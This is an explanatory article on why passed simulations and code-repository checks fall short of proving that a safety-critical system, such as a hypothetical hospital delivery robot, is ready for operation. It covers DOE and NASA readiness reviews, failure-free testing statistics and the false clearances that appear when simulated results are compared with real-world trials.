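# Limits of simulation and repository evidence as proof that a safety-relevant system is ready for operation

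## What is operational readiness, and what are simulation and repository evidence?

Operational readiness means that a system, together with its operators, procedures, equipment and support, can go into service safely at a given place. The term is common in nuclear work and spaceflight, where a failure can kill people or destroy something irreplaceable. Organisations in these fields hold a formal readiness review before they begin to operate.

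Developers collect a lot of evidence long before any such review. They run their software thousands of times against a simulated world. They also keep the code in a repository, which records every change, and run automatic checks whenever someone alters a line. Both kinds of tests can be repeated with little effort, and a developer can often report, truthfully, that everything passed. Readers can easily infer too much from that report. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a framework for assessing the test environments of AI systems, lists both "Simulation success treated as deployment proof" and the presentation of process evidence as safety evidence as threats to validity.

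As a fictional example, suppose a company builds a delivery robot for hospitals. The robot carries medicines and blood samples between the pharmacy and the wards, calls the lifts by radio, and shares the corridors with patients, visitors and beds. Its software has passed 10,000 out of 10,000 simulated deliveries and every check in the code repository.

### Simulation evidence

Simulation evidence consists of the results of running a system, or a model of it, in a modelled environment. Types of simulation differ in how much of the real system they include.

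The most abstract stage is model-in-the-loop testing, in which equations that represent the robot's steering move a point around a floor plan. It needs no finished software. In software-in-the-loop testing, the robot's real software makes the decisions, while a computer simulates the corridor, the people in it and the sensor readings. The 10,000 deliveries were simulated this way. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the same software runs on the robot's own circuit boards, and a test rig sends them artificial sensor signals and records the motor commands they return. Some developers add a stage in which the complete machine moves but part of its surroundings is still artificial (for cars, this is called vehicle-in-the-loop testing). In a field trial, the whole robot drives down a real corridor.

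The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) classes software-, hardware- and vehicle-in-the-loop testing as simulation. This grouping is sensible because all three use a model for at least part of the system's environment, however much real electronics the rig contains.

People often picture these stages as a sequence, but the order varies in practice. *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into software for defence, describes certification evidence that builds up from software-in-the-loop through hardware- and system-in-the-loop to real-world trials, provided that results from the cheaper stages continue to predict how the system behaves in operation. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test automated driving, found that engineers used simulation, proving grounds and public roads to complement one another, with no universally fixed sequence. This makes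 sense because a simulator can quickly stage many near-collisions that no one would attempt on a ward, while even a short trial on the ward may reveal an obstacle that nobody thought to model.

A simulation's value as evidence depends on its fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces the features of reality that matter for the question asked. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, a high-fidelity simulation typically has the exact processor, processor performance, timing, memory size and interfaces of the target system. NASA accepts validation on such a simulation but prefers the real platform when it is available. These criteria cover only the computer and its connections, so a simulation of a hospital robot could meet all of them and still leave out patients who stop suddenly.

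Every simulated run also has a test oracle, the rule or instrument that determines whether the run passed. If the robot's oracle is "arrived within ten minutes and touched nothing", a run in which the robot blocks a resuscitation team for forty seconds can still pass. The operational profile is the set of inputs and conditions that a system meets in service, and how often each occurs. A simulation of ten thousand deliveries through quiet corridors does not match the operational profile of a hospital at visiting time.

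A simulated pass is a false clearance if the robot then fails the same scenario in reality. Engineers look for false clearances with paired trials, running the same scenario both ways and comparing the results.

### Repository evidence

Repository evidence is whatever people can read from a code repository or run on it. The usual items are these:

- Tests are short programs that call some part of the software with chosen inputs and compare the result with an expected one. A unit test exercises one small part, and an integration test exercises several parts together.
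- Coverage is the share of the code, counted in lines or branches, that the tests execute.
- Static analysis is the work of tools that search the source code for known patterns of error without running it.
- Proofs are mathematical demonstrations that a program, or a model of it, has a stated property under stated assumptions.
- Review records show who read a change, what they objected to and who approved it.
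- Build records show which source code, compiler and libraries produced a given executable file, so that an engineer can confirm that the version on the robot is the version the company tested.
- Documents include requirements, hazard analyses, manuals and draft operating procedures.

Continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests software each time its code changes, combines many of these. A green tick beside a version means that it passed all the checks someone configured.

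*Integrated Design and Reproducible Feasibility Analysis of a Four-Wheel Rover* (2026) describes a script that runs 30 checks on the rover's software against mocks, which are programs that stand in for the hardware. The cases include repeated turns, invalid distances, cancelled commands and a record file that fails to open. The paper states that none of the checks exercises a radio receiver, a physical servo, a camera exposure, a storage device or a target for the LiDAR, the rover's laser rangefinder. It proposes physical tests as the next step, first with the rover held up on supports, then with tasks at a standstill, and only later with driving and tasks combined. These tests would also include faults, such as a brief loss of the LiDAR.

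Large test totals need the same care. *Factory-simulator* (2026), which is about manufacturing decisions and has no bearing on safety, reports 3,430 simulator tests. It separately reports 272 checks on the client software and its data transport, five on reporting bugs, and 18 on the guards that control continuation, and it warns against adding up counts of different checks. Another check replays eight saved runs covering 367 periods. This confirms that the engine executes stored decisions, but it does not show how good a new decision would be.

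The hospital robot's record also leaves out this kind of detail. "Every check passed" may cover both a spelling check on the manual and a proof about the braking logic. The company may well launch its simulated deliveries from continuous integration. If it does, some of the 10,000 runs are also among the repository checks, so the two results overlap.

### Verification, validation, certification and readiness

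Engineers distinguish four ideas, though in ordinary speech people use "tested", "approved" and "ready" interchangeably. The robot can satisfy each idea without satisfying the next.

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation means checking that it does what people need in its real setting. In its systems engineering requirements, NASA (2023) associates verification with the question "Did I build the product right" and validation with "Am I building the right product". The University of York's *System-level verification*, guidance for robots and autonomous systems, asks for evidence that the behaviour of the whole system satisfies the defined safety requirements. This evidence can come from real-world testing, simulation or formal proof, but it can only verify requirements that have been written down.

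Suppose the robot's specification says that it must stop for any obstacle in its path. The robot does so every time, and its maker has verified it on that point. Then nurses push a bed towards it at a run, and the robot stops dead in the middle of the corridor, where they needed it to pull aside. The maker had verified the robot but had not validated it. (Validation has a second use, for simulations: checking that a simulation matches reality closely enough for its stated purpose.)

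The company rewrites the specification, fixes the robot's behaviour and runs a supervised trial on a working ward. The robot now does what the staff need, but it still lacks certification. Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a product meets set requirements in a defined configuration and use. That body will probably want a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the robot is acceptably safe for this use in this setting.

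After the body certifies the robot, a different hospital buys one. The robot's certificate is valid, but the hospital is not ready to run it because its night staff have never seen the machine, its lifts lack the radio unit, and its fire plan was written before the purchase.

The four do not always come in this order, and writers do not always use the words this way. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses a formula to produce a "certification verdict". An AI agent that passes at least 95% of its simulated tests is approved, and the software then allows its deployment. Between 80% and 95%, an authorised person must review it, and below 80% the software blocks it. No outside body takes part, and an approved agent may have failed up to one simulated test in twenty. This verdict is a release threshold applied to simulation evidence. It may be useful, but a hospital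 that read "certified" in the usual sense would be badly misled.

Certification of any kind may also be less common than outsiders suppose. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) surveyed developers, and 24% of the 41 who answered the question about certification said their system had gone through a certification process. One of the standards they named was internal to the organisation. With so few respondents, the figure is only a rough guide.

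### How the US Department of Energy decides that a nuclear facility is ready

The Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart* (Order 425.1F, 5 August 2026) sets out how people at the department and its contractors sign off a nuclear facility as ready to start up or restart. It covers facilities in Hazard Categories 1 and 2, the more dangerous ones.

The contractor that runs the facility writes to the department, normally at least 90 days before the review, and submits a plan. The plan must address every core requirement or justify leaving any out. It also lists prerequisites, which should include engineering reviews, procedures, training, proof that the equipment works, and integrated testing. The contractor must complete these before the review starts or have approved compensatory measures in place. Passing every test therefore meets only some of the conditions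 for starting a readiness review.

Some prerequisites already test people as well as equipment. The EFCOG (2007) guidance for nuclear sites gives the example of two complete dry runs of the process without having to stop for an equipment or personnel problem or change the intent of a procedure.

A review by the department normally takes three weeks. The team spends one week on documents, one week on site interviewing staff and watching them work, and a final week writing its report. The plan can add demonstrations and drills. The team leader may not assess anything for which he or she is directly responsible. The same rule applies to every team member in reviews that the contractor runs, but in its own reviews the department applies it to members only "to the maximum extent possible".

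In its report, the team must conclude whether the startup can proceed safely, and members who disagree can add a minority opinion. The team classifies its findings as pre-start or post-start. The contractor must resolve pre-start findings before operations begin, but post-start findings may stay open if there is an approved plan to correct them. Then one official, the Startup Approval Authority, authorises the start in a memorandum. For the first startup of a reactor, this is the Secretary of Energy or a designee. For a restart after a shutdown of more than 24 months, it is a senior official of the contractor, so approval does not always come from outside the contractor.

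Attachment 4 of the order contains the fourteen core requirements, two of which concern only the department's own staff and oversight. Several are specific to nuclear work, such as radiation protection and criticality safety (the prevention of an accidental chain reaction). Most would make sense in a hospital: operating procedures, training and qualifications, maintenance, fire protection, emergency drills, quality assurance, and a system for finding and correcting deficiencies. For example, staff may use only the latest revision of each procedure, and critical spare parts must be at hand. Reviewers judge what staff know from examination results, interviews and direct observation of their work.

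One core requirement, where the operation calls for it, is a startup plan that provides for graded operation and further testing after the start. The testing is meant to confirm that the equipment works, the procedures are workable and the operators perform as they should. The department evidently does not expect even a successful review to settle every question about readiness.

The Department of Energy's (2013) readiness criteria for a uranium facility at its Y-12 site required reviewers to check that the facility had enough qualified operators for the expected shifts, and that the fire department, medical staff and maintenance crew were suitably trained for the use of hydrogen fluoride on site.

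### NASA's Operational Readiness Review

The Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-3006-2000* (2000) still used the name Operational Readiness Review for some of these exercises, and NASA uses the name today. NASA's review is meant to ensure that hardware, software, personnel, procedures, supporting capabilities and user documentation reflect the system as deployed and are ready for operations.

Before the review opens, the project should have finished all planned ground-based testing and resolved the failures and anomalies it revealed. The supporting equipment, documents and software tools should be at the site and tested, and users and operators should be trained, including in the contingency plans. The reviewers then apply success criteria, one of which is directly relevant to the hospital robot. NASA requires the testing to be consistent with the expected operational environment, and a project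 could finish every planned test without meeting that requirement.

The department's review leads to permission to start, while NASA's takes place when the certification for flight is still preliminary. The final certification comes at a later flight readiness review, so NASA examines operational readiness before certification is complete, the reverse of the order in the hospital story.

The Aerospace Corporation's *Ensure test procedure is operationally realistic*, part of a catalogue of assurance tasks, tells readiness reviewers to make sure that the test procedures were not set up merely to tick off requirements, and to assess how the developers validated their simulation tools. The company's *Operational Transition* has operations staff carry out the plans and procedures during testing, so that the trial covers them as well as the product. US law requires operational testing of major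 weapon systems before full production.

### The parts of readiness outside the simulator and the repository

The table pairs each of four parts of readiness from the two reviews with the closest match a developer is likely to have on file.

| Part of readiness | What the Department of Energy has reviewers examine | What NASA expects | Nearest item in a simulator or repository |
|---|---|---|---|
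| People | Enough qualified staff, whose knowledge shows in examinations, interviews and observed work | Trained users and operators, in place | A modelled operator; training material |
| Procedures | Approved procedures that reflect all modifications, in their latest revision | Written, verified and approved operations documents | The text of a procedure |
| Installed equipment | Working order, calibration records, open maintenance items, spare parts | Supporting products at the site, with tests complete | Design files; a model of the equipment |
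| Emergency response | Programmes of drills and exercises, with records of how they went | Complete contingency plans and staff trained in them | Simulated emergencies; the text of a plan |

The last column has an entry in every row, and some of these entries are valuable. A good simulator can train operators, and a repository is an excellent place to keep the current version of a procedure. But the entries in the middle columns are facts about a particular place at a particular time. A repository can hold the instruction "press the red button to stop the robot", but to find out whether the nurse on duty tonight knows where the button is, someone has to ask her or watch her press it. Similarly, a simulation that includes a fire alarm cannot establish that this hospital's porters have practised moving a stalled robot out of a fire doorway.

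Much of this is outside the maker's control. The hospital employs the nurses, maintains the lifts and writes the fire plan, so the maker could not produce the missing evidence alone. The maker has 10,000 simulated deliveries without a failure and a repository in which every check passed. Its customer wants to know whether the robot can start on Monday, and the maker has to decide what it can justifiably claim from this evidence.

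## How much does an unbroken run of passed tests prove?

The 10,000 simulated deliveries would count for most if the simulator were perfect, with each delivery drawn at random from those the robot will really make, no delivery influencing another, and the oracle catching every failure. Even then, 10,000 passes could not show that the robot never fails. They would only put an upper limit on how often it plausibly fails.

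### The bound from failure-free tests

If the robot fails on any one delivery with probability p, and deliveries are independent, it completes n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 10,000, the robot has a 37% chance of completing all 10,000 deliveries, so a perfect record doesn't rule out that failure rate. If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a perfect record is about 1 in 22,000, so the maker can safely rule out that rate.

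By convention, statisticians often draw the line at 5%. They look for the value of p at which an unbroken run would happen only one time in twenty, which means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The solution is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 passes, the maker can say with 95% confidence that the robot fails on no more than about 3 deliveries in 10,000. A robot at that limit would fail about once every 17 days if the hospital sent it out 200 times a day.

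Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that 95% confidence in the classical sense means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the robot is better than the bound. To calculate that probability, an assessor must start with some opinion of the robot formed before the tests.

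*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the bound as a rule for planning tests. The table applies this rule and extends it to one failure in a billion. For equipment that works on demand, such as an emergency shutdown system, the unit is one demand. For equipment that runs all the time, it is one hour of operation.

| Failure probability to exclude, per demand or per hour | Failure-free demands or hours for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
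|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

The last row corresponds to a real requirement. For civil transport aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the rate of catastrophic failure conditions at less than one per billion hours of operation, although this figure excludes software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. But a single machine would need about 342,000 years to accumulate three billion hours.

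### Butler and Finelli's calculation

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Software does not wear out, so they first had to explain what its probability of failure could mean. A program either meets its specification or does not. On their account, the randomness comes from the inputs the program receives from its environment. A small fraction of them trigger a fault, and nobody knows when the next such input will arrive.

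If each input has probability p of causing a failure and the program receives K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). When p is small, this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−Kpt).

Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission may be no more than one in a billion. At that limit, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. If they ran several copies side by side and stopped at the first failure, the expected wait would be about 114,000 years with 10 copies, 11,400 with 100, and 114 with 10,000. Fault-tolerant computers are very expensive, and Butler and Finelli thought a project could rarely afford to test more than ten.

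These are also the shortest possible tests of this kind. A single failure is a very poor sample, and a team that wanted 95% confidence from a run without failures would have to test for three times as long.

### Extrapolating from the bugs already fixed

Developers might hope to avoid the wait by using a reliability growth model, a formula fitted to the failure rates observed during debugging and extended to predict later ones. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.00077 after the sixth. On a logarithmic scale, the results fall roughly along a straight line.

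For a system that receives ten inputs a second, the one-in-a-billion requirement is 2.78 × 10^−15 per input. The line reaches this level after 23 fixes, but each remaining bug appears more rarely than the one before, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to find. Across six programs, the time to find the last necessary bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The calculation also makes the favorable assumption that the line stays straight far beyond any data.

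Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate had risen to 1,054 seconds, but testing had taken 70 times that long. Returns diminish because testers find the bugs that cause frequent failures early, and the bugs that remain rarely cause one. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

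A more serious weakness, according to Littlewood (2000) in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, is that the last fix may have introduced a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault could be. His conservative advice is to treat a program as new after each fix and count only the failure-free running since then. If the robot's maker fixed a bug after delivery 9,000, only the 1,000 passes since then count, and the bound rises to 3 failures in 1,000.

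### Writing the software more than once

Another way to seek very high reliability is to have separate teams each write a version of the same program and let the versions vote. Suppose each of three versions fails on one execution in a million. If they fail independently, two or more fail together on about three executions in a trillion. At one execution per second, this gives a failure probability of about 1 in 100 million per hour, and the developers need only test each version enough to establish its one-in-a-million figure.

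The calculation holds only if the versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli show that without this assumption, the hourly probability of failure could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. They describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

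Littlewood gives two reasons why this happens. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others, so an input that one team's program handles incorrectly is more likely to cause an error in the next team's program. Extra versions still seem to help. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, report a later analysis of Knight and Leveson's data in which the average improvement from three voting versions was a factor of five to nine. That is a useful improvement, but far smaller than the factor of several hundred thousand in the calculation above.

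At these levels, a developer cannot establish independence by testing either. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably reveal no joint failure. The developer might then assume independence and claim a failure probability of 3 in 10 billion per hour, about 300 times lower than the true figure.

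### Belief after failure-free running

Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. On their analysis, this observer should give the system a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. The observer would need to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure before giving it an even chance of surviving a billion more.

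An observer who already believes a system is reliable can draw a stronger conclusion from the tests, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier belief. In one example, a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but the developer will test it for only a thousand. To conclude that the system meets the requirement, the observer essentially has to believe that it does before the test begins.

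A good development process gives only limited support for such a belief. Littlewood and Strigini assume that a method has succeeded in all n projects where it was used and that nothing else is known about it. The probability that it succeeds again is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, this is about 92%, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the new system falls short. They add that for most methods nobody has collected even this much evidence.

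Extremely reliable software may still be possible. Littlewood and Strigini mention telephone switches in the United States that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that engineers can discover such reliability only after a great deal of use, so this evidence is not available when a customer must decide whether to start using a system.

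Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that the basic message of their earlier paper still held. Requirements had even become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had needed a failure probability of no more than 1 in 10 million per demand, while the equivalent for a proposed newer reactor was 1 in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also explained that they had not meant to set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, beyond which nobody could validate software, although other writers had often credited them with one. They said that how much anyone can show depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can pay for.

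### The same sum for driverless cars

American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. This is the 3/n bound again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

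Measuring the death rate takes much longer than setting an upper limit on it, because an estimate requires observing enough deaths. According to RAND figures reported by GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. That precision requires roughly 96 deaths, which is about how many would occur over that distance at the human rate.

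*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites another RAND figure, 5 billion miles, for demonstrating a 20% improvement on human drivers. It objects that RAND's model and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo use the Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection has some merit for estimates and comparisons, but it does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the binomial calculation at the start of this section.

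Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety in terms of deaths and injuries. Commercial driverless fleets now gather miles much faster than the test fleets of 2016 could, but those miles come after the decision to put the fleets into service.

### Systems that developers can test enough

Butler and Finelli identified an exception. Test time depends on how many inputs the system receives during its mission and on how quickly a tester can run each one. If inputs are rare in service and fast to test, a short test can cover years of operation. They calculated the expected test time for the same ten-hour requirement, assuming each test takes a tenth of a second.

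| How often an input arrives in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They doubted the exception would help much with the systems that concerned them. A flight control computer needs at least ten inputs a second, and its designers cannot slow it down. Slower systems tend to do more work on each input, and the tester has to check every answer.

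Protection systems, which act only when something has gone wrong, fit the exception better. At Sizewell B, the original target for the software-based part of the protection system was no more than 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. After a review of the whole plant, the regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 for the software, partly because a simpler hardware system backed it up. They relied on the quality of the development process and on extensive static analysis. Representative statistical testing was done only after the licence was granted, and it supported the 1 in 1,000 figure at high confidence.

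In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that quantification is practical in at least one meaningful case. His team at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory built an automated test environment for a control algorithm already in use. It ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. A claim of 1 failure in a million at 99% confidence takes 4.61 million tests, which a 32-core machine could complete in under eight minutes. If a program takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, the same machine could test all of its roughly 134 million possible inputs in less than a day. The tester would then not need a statistical bound, because no inputs would remain untested.

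Even a rough estimate of software's failure probability can be useful. Ashmore imagines a system that fails if component C fails, or if software A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B fails with probability 1 in 100 and C with probability 1 in 100,000. Engineers often enter an absurdly small figure for the software, so they focus on C. If the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for A, the pair fails ten times as often as C, and the engineers should start with the pair.

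He does not claim that the method works everywhere. For software that runs continuously, the 4.61 million tests become 4.61 million hours of testing. He also excludes mistakes in the requirements and interactions between software and people, which both matter a great deal on a hospital ward.

### Combining the tests with prior confidence

In practice, testers already know something about the system they are testing. Bishop and colleagues developed a method, now called conservative Bayesian inference, for combining an expert's existing confidence with the evidence from failure-free tests without overstating the result. The expert makes one statement about the system, and the assessor makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with it.

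In their worked example, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 5 demands in 10,000, a probability of 0.0005. The assessor takes the most pessimistic view consistent with this, assigning the 99% to a failure probability of exactly 0.0005 and the remaining 1% to a system that fails every time. The probability that the next demand fails is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495, about 21 times the expert's bound.

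The system now handles 50 demands without a failure, so it does not fail every time. The most pessimistic remaining assumption about the 1% of doubt is a failure probability of about 2%, because a system that bad would still pass 50 tests in a row more than a third of the time. Under this assumption, the safe figure falls to 0.000573, close to the expert's original claim.

Without the expert, 50 passes give a bound of only about 6%. The tests ruled out a terrible system, and the rest of the result came from the expert's judgement. More passes bring the figure closer to 0.0005 but never below it, unless the expert also allows some probability that the software has no faults. Anyone relying on the result therefore needs to know where the 99% came from. At Sizewell B, specialists with far more evidence than most projects collect could not agree on that kind of judgement.

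The same reasoning changes the question about driverless cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message on a system-safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock's approach ignores everything about a car except its accident-free mileage. Nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to what its developers could already claim about its safety. The message still describes Kalra and Paddock's simpler calculation as useful, because developers continue to claim great safety on seriously inadequate evidence.

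### The assumptions behind the bound

Every figure so far depends on the assumptions that the tests are independent, the system stays the same, the operational profile is correct and the oracle is reliable.

**Independence.** If the maker's simulator replays 100 different deliveries 100 times each, and the robot behaves identically on every replay, the 10,000 runs count as only 100 tests, and the bound is 3 in 100. Salako and Zhao studied cases where an assessor suspects that test results are connected but cannot be sure. In the extreme case, where the first result determines all the others, a system that fails on 1 demand in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are.

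Salako and Zhao's more surprising result is that a long run of passes can eventually reduce confidence. If an assessor thinks there is a small probability, such as 5%, that test results tend to repeat, their most cautious level of confidence rises as passes accumulate, peaks and then falls towards zero. If tests are independent, a longer flawless run is less likely to come from a system with faults, so the assessor begins to suspect that the tests were too easy or that the oracle missed failures. Preliminary results suggest that the effect is much weaker if the assessor also thinks the software might be free of faults.

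**An unchanged system.** Daniels and Tudor, who reject most statistical claims about software, insist that any change to the program restarts the count of passed tests unless someone can justify keeping the old results. Many teams change their code every day, so the maker needs to check how many of the 10,000 runs used the version now on the robot.

A program's own state can also change as it runs. Daniels and Tudor describe a counter that works 65,535 times and then returns to zero, so the program fails on its next execution. They also describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failing, then fails on 29 February 2020. They see such cases as reasons to distrust the whole probabilistic approach. Littlewood and other defenders of the approach reply that although a fault is deterministic, nobody knows when its trigger will occur.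 The examples do show that the probability of failure can change over time. If it rises, a bound based on early passes is too optimistic.

Ladkin and Littlewood require the operational profile, meaning the distribution of inputs, to be exactly the same in future use as in the record. In some software, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode, in which the software stops doing its normal job. A customer whose equipment occasionally produces that combination will see failures that never occurred in the supplier's records, even though the inputs match in every other respect.

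They also describe a developer who assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Testers cannot include a condition in the test profile if they do not know the software depends on it.

If the robot's oracle misses half of all failures at random, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. If it misses one kind of failure every time, such as blocking a resuscitation team, the runs provide no information about that failure, and more runs would not help.

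### What cheap computing changes

Butler and Finelli were thinking of physical copies running in real time. Suppose instead that a developer rents computing power for a million simulators, each running 100 times faster than reality. In 100 hours, they produce 10 billion simulated hours. If no failure occurs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10 billion per hour, better than the aviation figure of one in a billion. Testing that once required hundreds of thousands of years would take less than a week.

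The total simulated time doesn't show how long each run lasted. Each simulator covers only 10,000 simulated hours, or about fourteen months, so none of them would reveal a fault that appears after two years of continuous running. Daniels and Tudor say that running a million copies for an hour is not the same as running one copy for a million hours. The developer can correct this by running fewer simulators for longer, but only if someone notices the problem.

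Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the oracle had become more important than the number of tests. Doubts about the simulation's realism matter too. The figure of 3 in 10 billion describes the robot's behaviour in the simulated hospital, and it applies to the real hospital only if the simulation is right about everything that could make the robot fail.

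Suppose there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the simulator leaves out some hazard, perhaps a type of floor that confuses the robot's sensors, and that this hazard would cause a failure once every 1,000 real hours. This possibility alone contributes a failure probability of 1 in a million per hour, a thousand times the aviation figure. A simulator with this gap would also produce false clearances. Another 10 billion simulated hours would not change this figure, but a few thousand hours on real floors would probably reveal the hazard if it exists.

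## Why can a system pass in simulation and fail in the field?

A floor that confuses the robot's sensors is one of many things a simulator can leave out or get wrong. In simulation, wheels may grip too well, sensor readings may arrive too quickly, and patients may never change direction. Researchers have measured such errors by running the same scenarios in simulation and in reality, mostly with cars and household devices. Their samples are small, but in several of them, scenarios that passed in simulation failed in reality far more often than 3 times in 10,000, the limit that the robot's maker derived from its failure-free simulated runs.

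### False clearance risk

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, put a number on this kind of error. Their false clearance risk is the probability that a system fails a scenario in reality, given that it passed the same scenario in simulation:

false clearance risk = P(fails in reality | passes in simulation)

Engineers estimate how often a system will fail in the field after passing in simulation by running the same scenarios in both. If a hospital robot passes 50 scenarios in simulation and then fails 2 of them on the ward, the estimate is 4%.

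Simulators also produce false alarms, in which the system fails in simulation but would have passed in reality. These take up engineers' time, but false clearances are more serious because they can put a dangerous machine on a ward. The share of scenarios on which simulation and reality agree can therefore be misleading. If the robot would fail 5 out of 100 scenarios in reality but passes all 100 in simulation, the two agree 95% of the time even though the simulator misses every failure.

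An estimate also applies only to the conditions in which engineers measured it. Zhan and colleagues warn that engineers have to measure it again if the mix of scenarios, the equipment, the requirement or the time at which they check the result changes.

### Physics and sensors modelled too simply

Every simulator simplifies the world, and developers choose how much. Many driving simulators use rigid-body physics, which treats objects as unable to bend. According to *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2022), this reproduces basic movements and rotations but not crashes or inertia, even when the images look like photographs. Soft-body physics adds deformation and unevenly distributed mass, but generally needs more computing power. A rigid-body simulator might be accurate enough for an empty robot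 on a flat floor but not for one carrying a crate of saline bags down a ramp.

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) measured how often such simplifications change the verdict by running 592 driving scenarios in both a simplified simulator and a detailed one. For Autoware Mini, a driving system that runs on an experimental car in Estonia, the detailed simulator generated laser-scanner readings and modelled the car as a solid body. The simplified one gave the software the exact position of every obstacle and reduced the car's motion to a simple formula. The two simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, a route-planning system used on a research van in Munich.

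In most of the scenarios where the two simulators agreed, the car passed in both. It failed in both in only 1.7% of all scenarios. When the results differed, the car usually passed in the less detailed simulator and failed in the more detailed one, so the disagreements were mainly in scenarios that mattered for safety. The team had picked some scenarios by searching for ones likely to cause problems, so the simulators would probably agree more often about ordinary driving.

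The difference was greatest in a scenario where a slower vehicle cuts in front of the test car. Six automated searches in the detailed simulator ran 1,920 tests in total and found 772 failures. Six searches in the less detailed simulator ran almost twice as many tests, 3,675, but found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed.

To save computing time, Sorokin and colleagues trained a program to predict when the two simulators would agree, and used the faster, less detailed one only in those cases. This method found failures well, but it still produced false passes. When the team repeated a sample of the faster simulator's passes in the detailed one, the car failed 20% of them in a scenario with a crossing pedestrian and 16% in the FrenetiX scenario.

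The SimFusion study treats the detailed simulator as the truth, but that simulator is also a model. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compares simulation with a real car, a Lincoln running Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The team built a digital copy of a test track in California and simulated 1,294 right turns in which a pedestrian steps into the road, hesitates and then walks on. To pass, the car had to keep its centre more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre. It failed about 2% of the simulations. The team then selected seven of the simulated cases and tested them on the track in 23 runs, using a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

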